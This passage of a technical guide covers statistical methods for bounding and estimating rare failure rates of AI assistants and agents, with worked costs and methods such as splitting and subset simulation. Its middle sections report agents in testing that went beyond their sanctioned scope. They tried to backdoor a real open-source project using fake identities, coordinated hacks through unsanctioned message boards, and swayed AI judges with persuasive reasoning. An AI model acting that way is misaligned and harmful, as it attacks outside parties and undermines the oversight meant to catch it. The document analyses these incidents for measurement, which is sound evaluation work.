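An investigator who gets only text and can't use logit bias to make the failure common has to count failures in repeated runs. The count bounds the failure probability even if the failure never appears.

### When no failure appears

Suppose the investigator sends the day-45 refund request n times and the assistant declines every time. If the runs are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5 percent:

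(1 − p)^n = 0.05, hence p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical trials. The limit is close to 3/n when n is large, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is nearly −p when p is small. After 3,000 runs without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,000. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

A handful of re-runs says little. Twenty clean runs may feel reassuring, but they only rule out failure probabilities above 14 percent.

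The 95 percent is the method's long-run success rate, not the probability that p is below the limit. If p were exactly 1 in 1,000, about 5 percent of investigators who made 3,000 runs would see no failures and wrongly report that p is lower.

The limit is also an upper bound rather than an estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that guidance from drug regulators recommends using 3/n for the frequency of some side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. A company whose 3,000 tests were all clean before an incident can say that its system probably failed less than once in 1,000 runs, but the true rate could still be 1 in 10 million.

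The incident shows that p is above zero, but it doesn't belong in the count because it is the reason the investigator is making these runs. Adding it to 3,000 clean runs and reporting 1 in 3,001 would give roughly the same answer for a common failure as for a very rare one.

### Intervals when some runs fail

With x failures in n runs, the estimate is p̂ = x/n. The textbook 95 percent interval treats the error as normally distributed:

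p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This interval fails badly for rare events. If x is 0, it runs from 0 to 0, as if the investigator had proved the failure impossible. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when p is 0.005, the interval contains the true value 94.5 percent of the time with 591 runs but only 79.2 percent with 592.

The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15 percent of all samples. Their interval ends at about 2.96/n, which is just above the true rate of 0.005 at 591 runs and just below it at 592, so at 592 runs all of these intervals miss the true rate. For any fixed n, the interval's reliability falls to zero as p does, because nearly every sample then has no failures.

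Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the same interval on simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 questions and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 95 percent interval contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time. Few of these rates were close to zero, so the result understates how often the interval misses the true rate when failures are rare.

Three alternatives work better:

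- **Clopper–Pearson** finds the lowest and highest values of p that are compatible with the count. At the lower limit, x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5 percent. At the upper limit, x or fewer would. It contains the true value at least 95 percent of the time whatever p is, but is often wider than necessary.
- **Wilson** also uses the normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate p instead of from p̂. It keeps every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so it doesn't collapse when x is 0.
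- **Bayesian intervals** start from a prior, a distribution that describes what the investigator believed about p before the runs. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the interval covers its middle 95 percent.

For 10,000 runs, the four intervals are as follows, in failures per 10,000:

| Failures seen | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, even prior |
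|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 | 0.03 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.18 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.24 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.5 to 18.4 |

The limit for zero failures is 3.7 here instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side. By 100 failures, the choice of method changes either limit by only about 2 in 10,000.

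The three alternatives agree on the upper limit but differ on the lower one, especially when there is only one failure. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because Clopper–Pearson is too wide. That is good advice for benchmark scores, but a dispute over a rare failure may depend on the lower limit. If the true failure rate were 0.17 per 10,000, about 16 percent of samples would contain at least one failure, and Wilson's interval would exclude the true rate in all of them. Brown and colleagues also found sharp drops in Wilson's reliability near zero. Clopper–Pearson is safer when someone has to rely on the lower limit.

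Bayesian intervals depend heavily on the prior when failures are rare. The even prior gives a 99 percent chance that p is above 1 in 100 before the first run. After 3,000 clean runs, its median estimate is about 1 in 4,300, whether the true value is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. A prior that favors rare failures would give a lower figure, but the difference would come from the prior, because 3,000 clean runs aren't enough to distinguish those two values.

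### What the runs cost

At prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a call with 1,000 of each costs $0.024. The table gives the number of runs and the cost for three goals:

| Failure probability | See one failure with 95% probability | Upper limit about twice the true value | 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 runs, $7 | 600 runs, $14 | 9,900 runs, $240 |
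| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 runs, $72 | 6,000 runs, $144 | 100,000 runs, $2,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 runs, $720 | 60,000 runs, $1,440 | 1 million runs, $24,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 runs, $7,200 | 600,000 runs, $14,400 | 10 million runs, $240,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million runs, $72,000 | 6 million runs, $144,000 | 100 million runs, $2.4 million |

The first goal takes the same number of runs as showing that p is below the value in the left-hand column if no failure appears. But if p is close to that value, one probably will. The second goal allows for this by using enough runs to expect six failures, for which the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is 11.8, about twice as many. The last goal uses the 1/(pε²) formula, which is based on the standard error. A 95 percent interval that extends 10 percent either side of the estimate takes nearly four times as many runs.

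Loose upper limits need far fewer samples than tight ones. For a true rate of 5 percent, *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives a sample size of 312 for an upper limit of 7.5 percent and 5,711 for a limit of 5.5 percent. The loose limit is usually enough for a dispute about orders of magnitude.

Investigators also have to pay for judging the replies. In an experiment by Broadwater, each call used about 600 input and 300 output tokens, and the automated judge used another 800 input and 100 output tokens. At the prices above, the reply costs $0.0084 and the judgment $0.0052, so judging makes up 38 percent of the total. Hidden reasoning can add much more, since increasing a call's output from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens raises its cost 8.5-fold, to $0.204.

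Agents cost even more to test because they usually reread the whole history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, half written by the model and half returned by a tool. The model then reads about 9.9 million tokens and writes 100,000, for a total of about $42 per run. A 95 percent chance of seeing a failure at least once costs about $12,000 for a 1-in-100 failure and about $125,000 for a 1-in-1,000 failure. If the provider charged 90 percent less for input it had already processed, a run would cost about $7. The 1-in-1,000 failure would then cost about $20,000 to find, compared with $72 in a single-reply system.

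### Ten runs in 122

*Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives both the number of failures and the number of runs, which few incident reports do. The institute was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, where agents had to solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to get it approved.

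Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.0 to 14.6 percent by the Clopper–Pearson method and 4.5 to 14.4 percent by Wilson's. The report also counts 19 separate actions, but several came from the same run, so 19 in 122 isn't a failure rate.

The pooled figure hides large differences. AISI attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

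| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The 8 percent figure depends on AISI's mix of models, and more Mythos 5 runs would probably have raised it. The separate rows don't compare the models fairly either. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI's report doesn't establish that the models ran under matching conditions. Each row also pools two networks, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of scope.

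AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Willison (2026), a blogger who covers AI, found the attacks unsurprising under those conditions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such actions are elsewhere.

The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub and offered to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents also found and followed its instructions for reusing its accounts. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have failed because an earlier one did. The intervals in the table don't account for this, so they are probably too narrow.

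Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side of 8.2 percent would take about 2,900 runs, even if runs were independent and all had the same failure probability. At $42 each, they would cost about $120,000. According to The Hacker News, one agent spent 34 hours trying to insert the code. If every run took that long, 2,900 runs would take 100 machines about six weeks.

### Studies that sample the same prompt many times

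Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, sends each prompt many times. The main experiment used about 90 prompts from 18 categories of safety risk and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. An ordinary benchmark-style test took three replies per prompt at temperature 0. The repeated test took 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. For every model, more prompts produced at least one failure in the repeated test.

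The definition of failure made a large difference. At temperature 0, with 9,000 replies per model, an automated judge labelled each reply:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Also failing to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

An investigator should therefore fix the failure set before looking at the counts, because otherwise they could choose one that makes whichever model they prefer look better.

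In a preliminary test of Gemma, the average failure rate was 5.5 percent at temperature 0 and 7.6 percent at temperature 1. Broadwater takes the failures at temperature 0 as evidence that unsafe replies occur at random even at that setting, but a few prompts that fail every time would produce the same average. Repeated replies at temperature 0 should be nearly identical, so 9,000 of them may carry little more information than one reply to each of the 90 prompts. For the main experiment, Broadwater computed error bars by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for this.

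Broadwater also found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 replies per prompt, and suggests stopping once they do. That works for failure rates of several percent. But if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, 50 replies will contain no failures 95 percent of the time. The estimate then looks stable at zero, although the upper confidence bound is still 5.8 percent.

The study by Angell and colleagues collected many more replies, 10,000 per request. For the safest of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, 82 percent of requests produced no harmful reply, so each of those has an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. But each limit has a 5 percent risk of being wrong if the true value lies just above it, and with 313 requests up to 16 limits could be wrong. For 95 percent confidence that all of them hold, the limit must be 8.7 in 10,000, because ln(313/0.05) is about 8.7.

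### When to stop

The formulas so far assume that the investigator chose n in advance. Many investigators would instead keep sampling until the failure appears and then report 1/n. On average, that estimate is too high by a factor of about ln(1/p), because early failures give very large values. For the refund assistant, the average estimate is about nine times the true probability.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is less affected. If the first failure comes on run 1,000, the interval extends from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, which is still valid, though the upper limit is higher than necessary. The 3/n limit is also valid if the plan was to stop at the first failure or after a fixed number of clean runs.

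Throwing away bad results is much worse. Suppose a company restarts its count after every failure and publishes only the final streak of 3,000 clean runs. If the true failure probability is 1 in 500, the company needs about 200,000 runs on average to get such a streak, which cost about $4,900. It could then claim an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, half the true value. An outsider can only detect this by seeing the complete log of runs.

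Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. An investigator who recalculates a 95 percent interval after every run, and stops as soon as it excludes the company's claimed rate, will eventually exclude that rate even if it is correct. Sequential methods are designed for checking results as they come in.

One method fixes the number of failures, r, instead of the number of runs. The investigator keeps sampling until the r-th failure, on run N, and estimates the failure probability p as (r − 1)/(N − 1), which is right on average. With r = 100, the relative error is about 10 percent whatever p is. This is useful when nobody knows how rare the failure is, but the number of runs required has no upper limit.

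Another method compares two specific claims. Suppose the company says p is at most 1 in 10,000 and the customer says it is 1 in 100. After each run, the investigator updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at 1 in 100 divided by their probability at 1 in 10,000. A failure multiplies the ratio by 100, and a clean run divides it by 1.01. If the company is right, the ratio has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, however long the test goes on, so the investigator can reject the company's claim as soon as it reaches 20. One failure in the first 162 runs is enough. After 302 clean runs, the ratio falls below 1/20, and the investigator can reject the customer's claim by the same reasoning. This is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

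To get an interval that remains valid at every moment, the investigator can replace the customer's single value with an average over all values of p from 0 to 1. With no failures, the averaged probability of the results is 1/(n + 1), so the investigator can exclude any p for which

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1/(20(n + 1)), which gives an upper limit of about ln(20(n + 1))/n

After 3,000 clean runs, this limit is 1 in 270 instead of 1 in 1,000, so being free to stop at any moment makes it nearly four times as high. Planning a few checks in advance raises it less. With five checks, an investigator can use 99 percent confidence each time, which raises the limit after n clean runs from 3/n to 4.6/n.

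### Runs that depend on each other

Correlation between runs can make a sample with no failures almost uninformative. Suppose the refund assistant fails only on days when a faulty update is active, which is 5 percent of days, and on those days it fails in 1 run out of 50 on average. The overall failure probability is 1 in 1,000. If the investigator makes all 3,000 runs on one day, there is a 95 percent chance that the update is inactive and no run fails. If the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5 percent.

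When runs come in batches of m, statisticians often summarize the loss as an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same batch. With 30 batches of 100 runs and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 275 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 90. The correction is rough, and investigators can't estimate ρ from the data if no run fails.

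When failures do occur, the investigator can compare batches. If one day has ten failures and nine other days have none, the runs aren't independent. The investigator can adjust standard errors for batches, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the adjusted intervals were still unreliable in small samples. They favor Bayesian models that give each batch its own failure rate. It is better to spread runs across days and accounts so that less adjustment is needed.

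Agents need stricter separation because they can communicate. AISI's agents communicated through GitHub. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Counting each participating agent as a separate failure would be misleading, since one agent's idea could have spread to all the others. When estimating a failure frequency, it is better to count the whole group of connected agents as one unit, which makes this incident a single observation.

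### When the judge is wrong

When there are thousands of replies, an automated judge usually counts the failures, and its mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose the true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 safe replies. A million runs would produce about 100 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. About nine in ten flags would be false, and the flag rate would be about eleven times the failure probability.

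If the judge flags a share s of real failures and a share a of safe replies, the flag rate is

f = p × s + (1 − p) × a, hence p = (f − a)/(s − a)

The correction works well for common failures, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, f is 0.0011 and a is 0.001. If a were 0.0009, the corrected estimate would double, and if it were 0.0011, the estimate would be about zero. To keep the estimate's error within 10 percent of p, the investigator would need people to check about 10 million safe replies. Keeping it within 50 percent would still take 400,000.

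Chance variation adds further error. In 100,000 runs, the investigator expects 10 real failures and 100 false alarms, and the total number of flags has a standard error of about 10. Even if the investigator knows the false-alarm rate *a* exactly, the corrected estimate is negative about one time in six.

Investigators also have to measure the judge's false-alarm rate on replies similar to the refund assistant's. A judge may flag one harmless phrase every time, and if the assistant uses that phrase often, the judge's average accuracy on a benchmark is a poor predictor of its accuracy on the assistant's replies.

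Reading the flagged replies solves most of this problem. A million runs produce 1,100 flags, which one person could check in about 37 hours at two minutes each. The investigator then counts confirmed failures and doesn't need to know *a*.

Missed failures are harder to find, because they are among the replies that nobody reads. If the judge catches only half of all failures, 3,000 runs without a flag give an upper limit of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. In general the limit is 3/(n × s), where n is the number of runs and s is the share of failures the judge catches. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises reviewers who find no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged replies are failures, someone would have to read 30,000 of them and find no failures. Investigators can instead test the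 judge on known failures, including the incident transcript, but the failures it misses may be of a different kind.

A failing agent may also explain its actions in a way that persuades the judge. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used AI models similar to the ones involved to analyze what the agents had done. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' reasoning often swayed it (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). A judge like that will miss more failures that come with a plausible justification, so a catch rate measured on simpler examples would be too high for them.

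A program can detect some failures without a judge. If the refund assistant issues refunds through a payment tool, the program can count the runs in which the assistant called that tool after day 30, with almost no false alarms and without interpreting what the assistant wrote.

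## Estimating failures too rare for plain sampling

Plain sampling takes about 100 million runs to measure a 1-in-a-million failure probability to within 10 percent. Three families of methods aim to use far fewer runs, and all can work from text alone. Splitting copies the partial replies that look closest to failure. Subset simulation moves step by step towards prompts that produce worse replies. Extrapolation measures the failure probability on many inputs and projects how high it would go in a much larger set. Importance sampling also aims to reduce the number of runs, but it needs probabilities that most outsiders can't get.

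| Method | What it estimates | What the investigator needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Failure probability on one input | Restarts from a partial reply or a saved agent run | Partial replies show early signs of failure |
| Subset simulation | Failure probability over a chosen distribution of prompts | A graded score for replies and a way to change prompts slightly | Prompts close to a bad one also tend to be bad |
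| Extrapolation | Risk across a large number of inputs | A sample of real inputs, some of which already fail occasionally | The worst inputs continue the pattern of the slightly less bad ones |

### Splitting partial replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) adapts a splitting method that researchers first used in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. The original model generates every token. The method only determines which partial replies get more continuations, and it weights each one so that the copies don't distort the estimate.

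Suppose the refund assistant restates the purchase date before its verdict. It gets the date wrong in 2 percent of replies and then approves 5 percent of the time, but it never approves after a correct date. The failure probability is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. With 100 replies, the method works like this:

1. **Start.** Each of the 100 empty replies gets a weight of 0.01, so the weights add up to 1.
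2. **Extend.** The model writes the first sentence of each reply. In this run, 98 replies state the right date and 2 state a wrong one.
3. **Group.** The investigator groups the replies by date. The group with the right date has a total weight of 0.98, and the other has 0.02.
4. **Copy and drop.** The investigator draws 50 replies from each group, with repeats allowed and with heavier replies more likely to come up. The 50 copies share their group's weight equally, so each copy with the right date weighs 0.0196 and each copy with a wrong date weighs 0.0004.
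5. **Finish.** The model completes all 100 replies. If three of those with a wrong date end in approval, the estimate is 3 × 0.0004 = 0.0012.

For longer replies, the investigator repeats steps 2 to 4 at several checkpoints. In this example, plain sampling with 100 replies would find no approvals 90 percent of the time, and it would need about 950 replies to match the accuracy of splitting.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, however the investigator groups the replies. To see why, let wᵢ be the weight of partial reply i and qᵢ the probability that it will end in failure. Now follow the total

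S = Σ wᵢqᵢ

At the start every reply is empty, so every qᵢ equals the failure probability p, and S = p. Extending a reply may raise or lower its qᵢ, but the average over all possible continuations equals the old value, so S stays the same on average. Copying doesn't change the average either. In a group with total weight W, each of the n copies has a probability of wᵢ/W of being reply i, and it gets a weight of W/n. The expected contribution of reply i is therefore

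n × (wᵢ/W) × (W/n) × qᵢ = wᵢqᵢ

which is what it was before. Both n and W cancel, so neither the grouping nor the number of copies matters. At the end each qᵢ is 1 or 0, and S is the estimate. The proof requires only that every group keeps at least one copy and that the investigator chooses groups without knowing how the replies will continue.

A bad grouping can still make any single estimate useless. If the investigator had put all 100 replies in one group, the draw would often have left out the two with a wrong date, and the method would have been less accurate than plain sampling.

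Liu and colleagues compared groupings on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The failure was a toxic story, as scored by an automated classifier, and a large plain sample put its probability at 1.24 in 100,000 for the prompt below. Each run of the method used 14,336 stories. The row for plain sampling comes from the standard formulas:

| How the method grouped partial stories | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
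|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, no groups | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| At random | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity of the text so far | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal representations, later by toxicity (best version) | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% | 2.16 |

An outsider can't read internal representations, so the toxicity row is the relevant one. There the method did worse than plain sampling, because a score for the text so far measures how toxic the story already is. Early on, a story that will turn toxic looks like any other, so the method copies the wrong ones. A sample full of failures can also be misleading. With this grouping, 97 percent of the finished stories were toxic, but many probably continued copies of the same few beginnings, and the estimates varied more than those from plain sampling.

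The gain from internal representations is also modest. The best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but another version only matched it. The reference value rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its relative error is about 28 percent. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the average estimates came within 1 to 4 percent of this value, but differences that small are noise.

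The method did no better on larger models. For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues report results in three categories, averaged over five runs of 1,024 replies. The last column shows the standard error that plain sampling would have with the same 5,120 replies:

| Category | Reference probability | Error, grouping by text score | Error, using internal representations | Plain sampling |
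|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 46% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 61% | 26% | 28% |

Liu and colleagues describe the version with a text score as competitive with two importance-sampling methods. That may be true, but plain sampling was probably the better choice because failures this common don't need a method for rare events. The results also don't show how a text score would perform on a large model with a failure probability of one in a million.

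An investigator who knows something about the failure can improve on a general score. For example, a simple program can detect a wrong purchase date, which a toxicity classifier would miss. If the investigator finds a possible early sign like this in the incident transcript, grouping by it takes no extra effort and can't bias the result. Liu and colleagues also suggest grouping partial replies by meaning, using a separate text-embedding model that outsiders can run, but they didn't test this.

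Splitting makes the usual confidence intervals invalid, because copies of the same beginning aren't independent. To measure the uncertainty, the investigator has to repeat the whole procedure and look at the spread of the estimates. A single run still gives a 95 percent lower limit, which is the estimate divided by 20, or 0.00006 in the refund example. This works because the estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it can be 20 or more times the true value at most 5 percent of the time. There is no matching upper limit, and an estimate of zero doesn't justify the 3/n rule.

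The samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes later. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a run on another prompt, the failure probability rose from 0.00004 to 0.0003. Grouping by toxicity gave an estimate 14 percent off, while two importance-sampling methods aimed at the original failures gave estimates about 60 percent too low. An investigator who discovers that the judge missed a type of failure can therefore relabel the replies and add up the weights again.

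### Restarting replies and agents

Splitting requires an API that continues a supplied prefix. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe a related method with the same requirement. It cuts a finished reply at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps either the old or the new version, favoring higher scores. A final correction removes the effect of that preference. They say the method needs only completions and would work through standard APIs, but many commercial APIs no longer let callers continue a partial reply.

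Dorman and colleagues measured how often an 8-million-parameter story model writes text that is very hard to read. Their method estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could reach with the same number of generated tokens. It used more than 400 million tokens for stories of 100 tokens each, which would cost about $8,000 at $20 per million output tokens. Doubling the number of steps still changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full value, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

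Splitting may be more practical for agents than for single replies, because a developer can restart an agent's run after each tool call by resending the history with its encrypted reasoning. If the refund assistant sometimes fails after a database timeout, the investigator can group runs by whether the lookup timed out and make more copies of those where it did.

If the agent has changed something outside the conversation, each copy needs the history and its own version of the files, databases and accounts as they were at the checkpoint. Otherwise one copy may look for a file that another has deleted, and the proof no longer applies. In a test environment, the investigator can save and duplicate a virtual machine, but nobody can duplicate the open internet, where the agents in AISI's tests created accounts and left messages for each other.

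### Moving towards worse prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RARETRAP, which varies the input rather than keeping it fixed as splitting does. It estimates how often random prompts push a model past some limit, such as 20,000 tokens in a reply.

RARETRAP first needs a distribution of prompts that anyone can sample from. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses a fixed formula to convert them into 40 tokens, which need not form a sentence. The formula picks the nearest token for each position using the embeddings of a small open model, called the surrogate. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent each token. RARETRAP then sends the text to the model under test. The surrogate only helps build prompts, so the tested model can be a complete black box.

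The next step is subset simulation, an engineering method from 2001 for estimating how often structures fail. It replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and Fₘ is the failure itself, then

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

RARETRAP sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. The shortest of those replies sets the first threshold. RARETRAP then slightly changes the random numbers that generate each kept prompt and sends the new prompt. If the reply is still above the threshold, the new prompt joins the set and becomes the starting point for the next change. Otherwise, the old prompt is counted again. An extra check on each number keeps the prompts in proportion to their original probability. Without it, the search would drift towards prompts that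 almost never occur. After 900 such steps, the set again has 1,000 prompts, counting repeats, all above the threshold, and the next round begins.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. One prompt in ten passed each threshold, and 33.5 percent of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. If the prompts in each set were independent, the relative error would be about 17 percent, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to match it. The real error is larger because each new prompt is a modified version of an old one.

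### What RARETRAP's estimates mean

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for overlong replies and replies that repeat themselves. RARETRAP starts with 200 random prompts and stops if at least 20 of them cause a failure. Sixteen of the 40 tests on open models stopped there, so their results come from plain sampling, without subset simulation, and cover only failures with estimated probabilities of at least 10 percent. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. The other 24 tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts.

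The two commercial models were tested only for overlong replies:

| Model and reasoning effort | Limit in tokens | Estimated probability | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 0.0131 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 0.000335 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 0.000233 | 3,700 |

GPT-5.4's failure was common enough for plain sampling, which would have given a relative error of about 20 percent with the same 1,900 prompts. In nearly all of its failures, hidden reasoning used up the token limit and the model returned no visible text. Length is a convenient measure here because the API counts hidden tokens even though it doesn't show them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the random prompts, so the estimate describes the model and filter together.

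Eshra and colleagues present these figures only as reference measures for comparing models on the same artificial prompts. The figures don't show how often customers would see such replies. Changing the surrogate alone changed Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's estimated probability of an overlong reply by a factor of 59, from 0.545 with prompts built from the model's own embeddings to 0.0093 with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B. Both estimates may be correct, because they describe different sets of prompts. Increasing the prompt length from 40 to 80 tokens raised one of Qwen3-14B's estimates from 0.0004 to 0.012.

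An investigator could replace the artificial prompts with realistic ones. For the refund assistant, the random numbers could set the purchase date, the price, the customer's tone and the order of the sentences. The estimate would then apply to refund requests, but its accuracy would depend on how closely the chosen distribution matches what customers send.

The score is harder to replace. Subset simulation needs to rank replies by how bad they are, but the assistant only approves or declines. If the first 1,000 replies are all refusals, they all score zero, and the investigator can't pick out the worst tenth to keep. The investigator would need a graded substitute, such as how much sympathy a refusal expresses, and this would work only if sympathetic refusals come from prompts that are close to causing an approval.

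Ties can also bias the estimate without stopping the method. In one test of Qwen3-14B, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens. Because of this tie, one step excluded fewer than nine tenths of the prompts, so multiplying by 0.1 for that step makes the final probability too low. Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for that test. An investigator should look at the series of thresholds before trusting the final probability.

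Eshra and colleagues also compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four settings. In all four, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within plain sampling's 95 percent confidence interval. Plain sampling can check only failures that are common enough to count, and they don't claim accuracy for much smaller probabilities. At those levels, the prompts with fairly long replies may not lead to the worst ones. The search would then spend its later rounds on the wrong kind of prompt and miss a more common route to failure.

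### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare failure without trying to produce it. The method by Jones and colleagues measures the failure probability on perhaps 1,000 inputs, then uses the highest values to forecast the highest probability among 100,000 or a million inputs.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one input in n exceeds. The method converts each probability p into a score

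ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape. In that case, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls along a straight line:

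ln(share of inputs above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

One input in n is a share of 1/n, so the score it exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake.) Converting back to probabilities gives a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

In practice, the method fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

Suppose one refund request in 100 has a failure probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The corresponding values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by two thirds. The forecasts are:

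| Number of inputs | −ln Q | Forecast failure probability on the worst input |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 |

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the value for one in 1,000 inputs were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million inputs would be fifty times lower, at 0.0013.

From Q(n), the method can forecast three kinds of risk:

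- **Worst-query risk** is the highest failure probability among n inputs.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of inputs whose failure probability exceeds a chosen limit, such as 50 percent.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one failure when each of n inputs gets one reply, or 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

None of these needs log-probabilities unless the investigator measures each input's risk by the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword, rather than by the share of sampled replies that contain the keyword.

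### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested two Claude models from 2024 along with their base models. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against larger sets:

| Forecast | Measured by | Average error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, up to 90,000 requests | Probability of a fixed sentence | 1.7 |
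| Aggregate risk, up to 500,000 requests, from 1,000 | Probability of a fixed sentence | 1.3 |
| Behavior frequency | Probability of a keyword | 0.8 |

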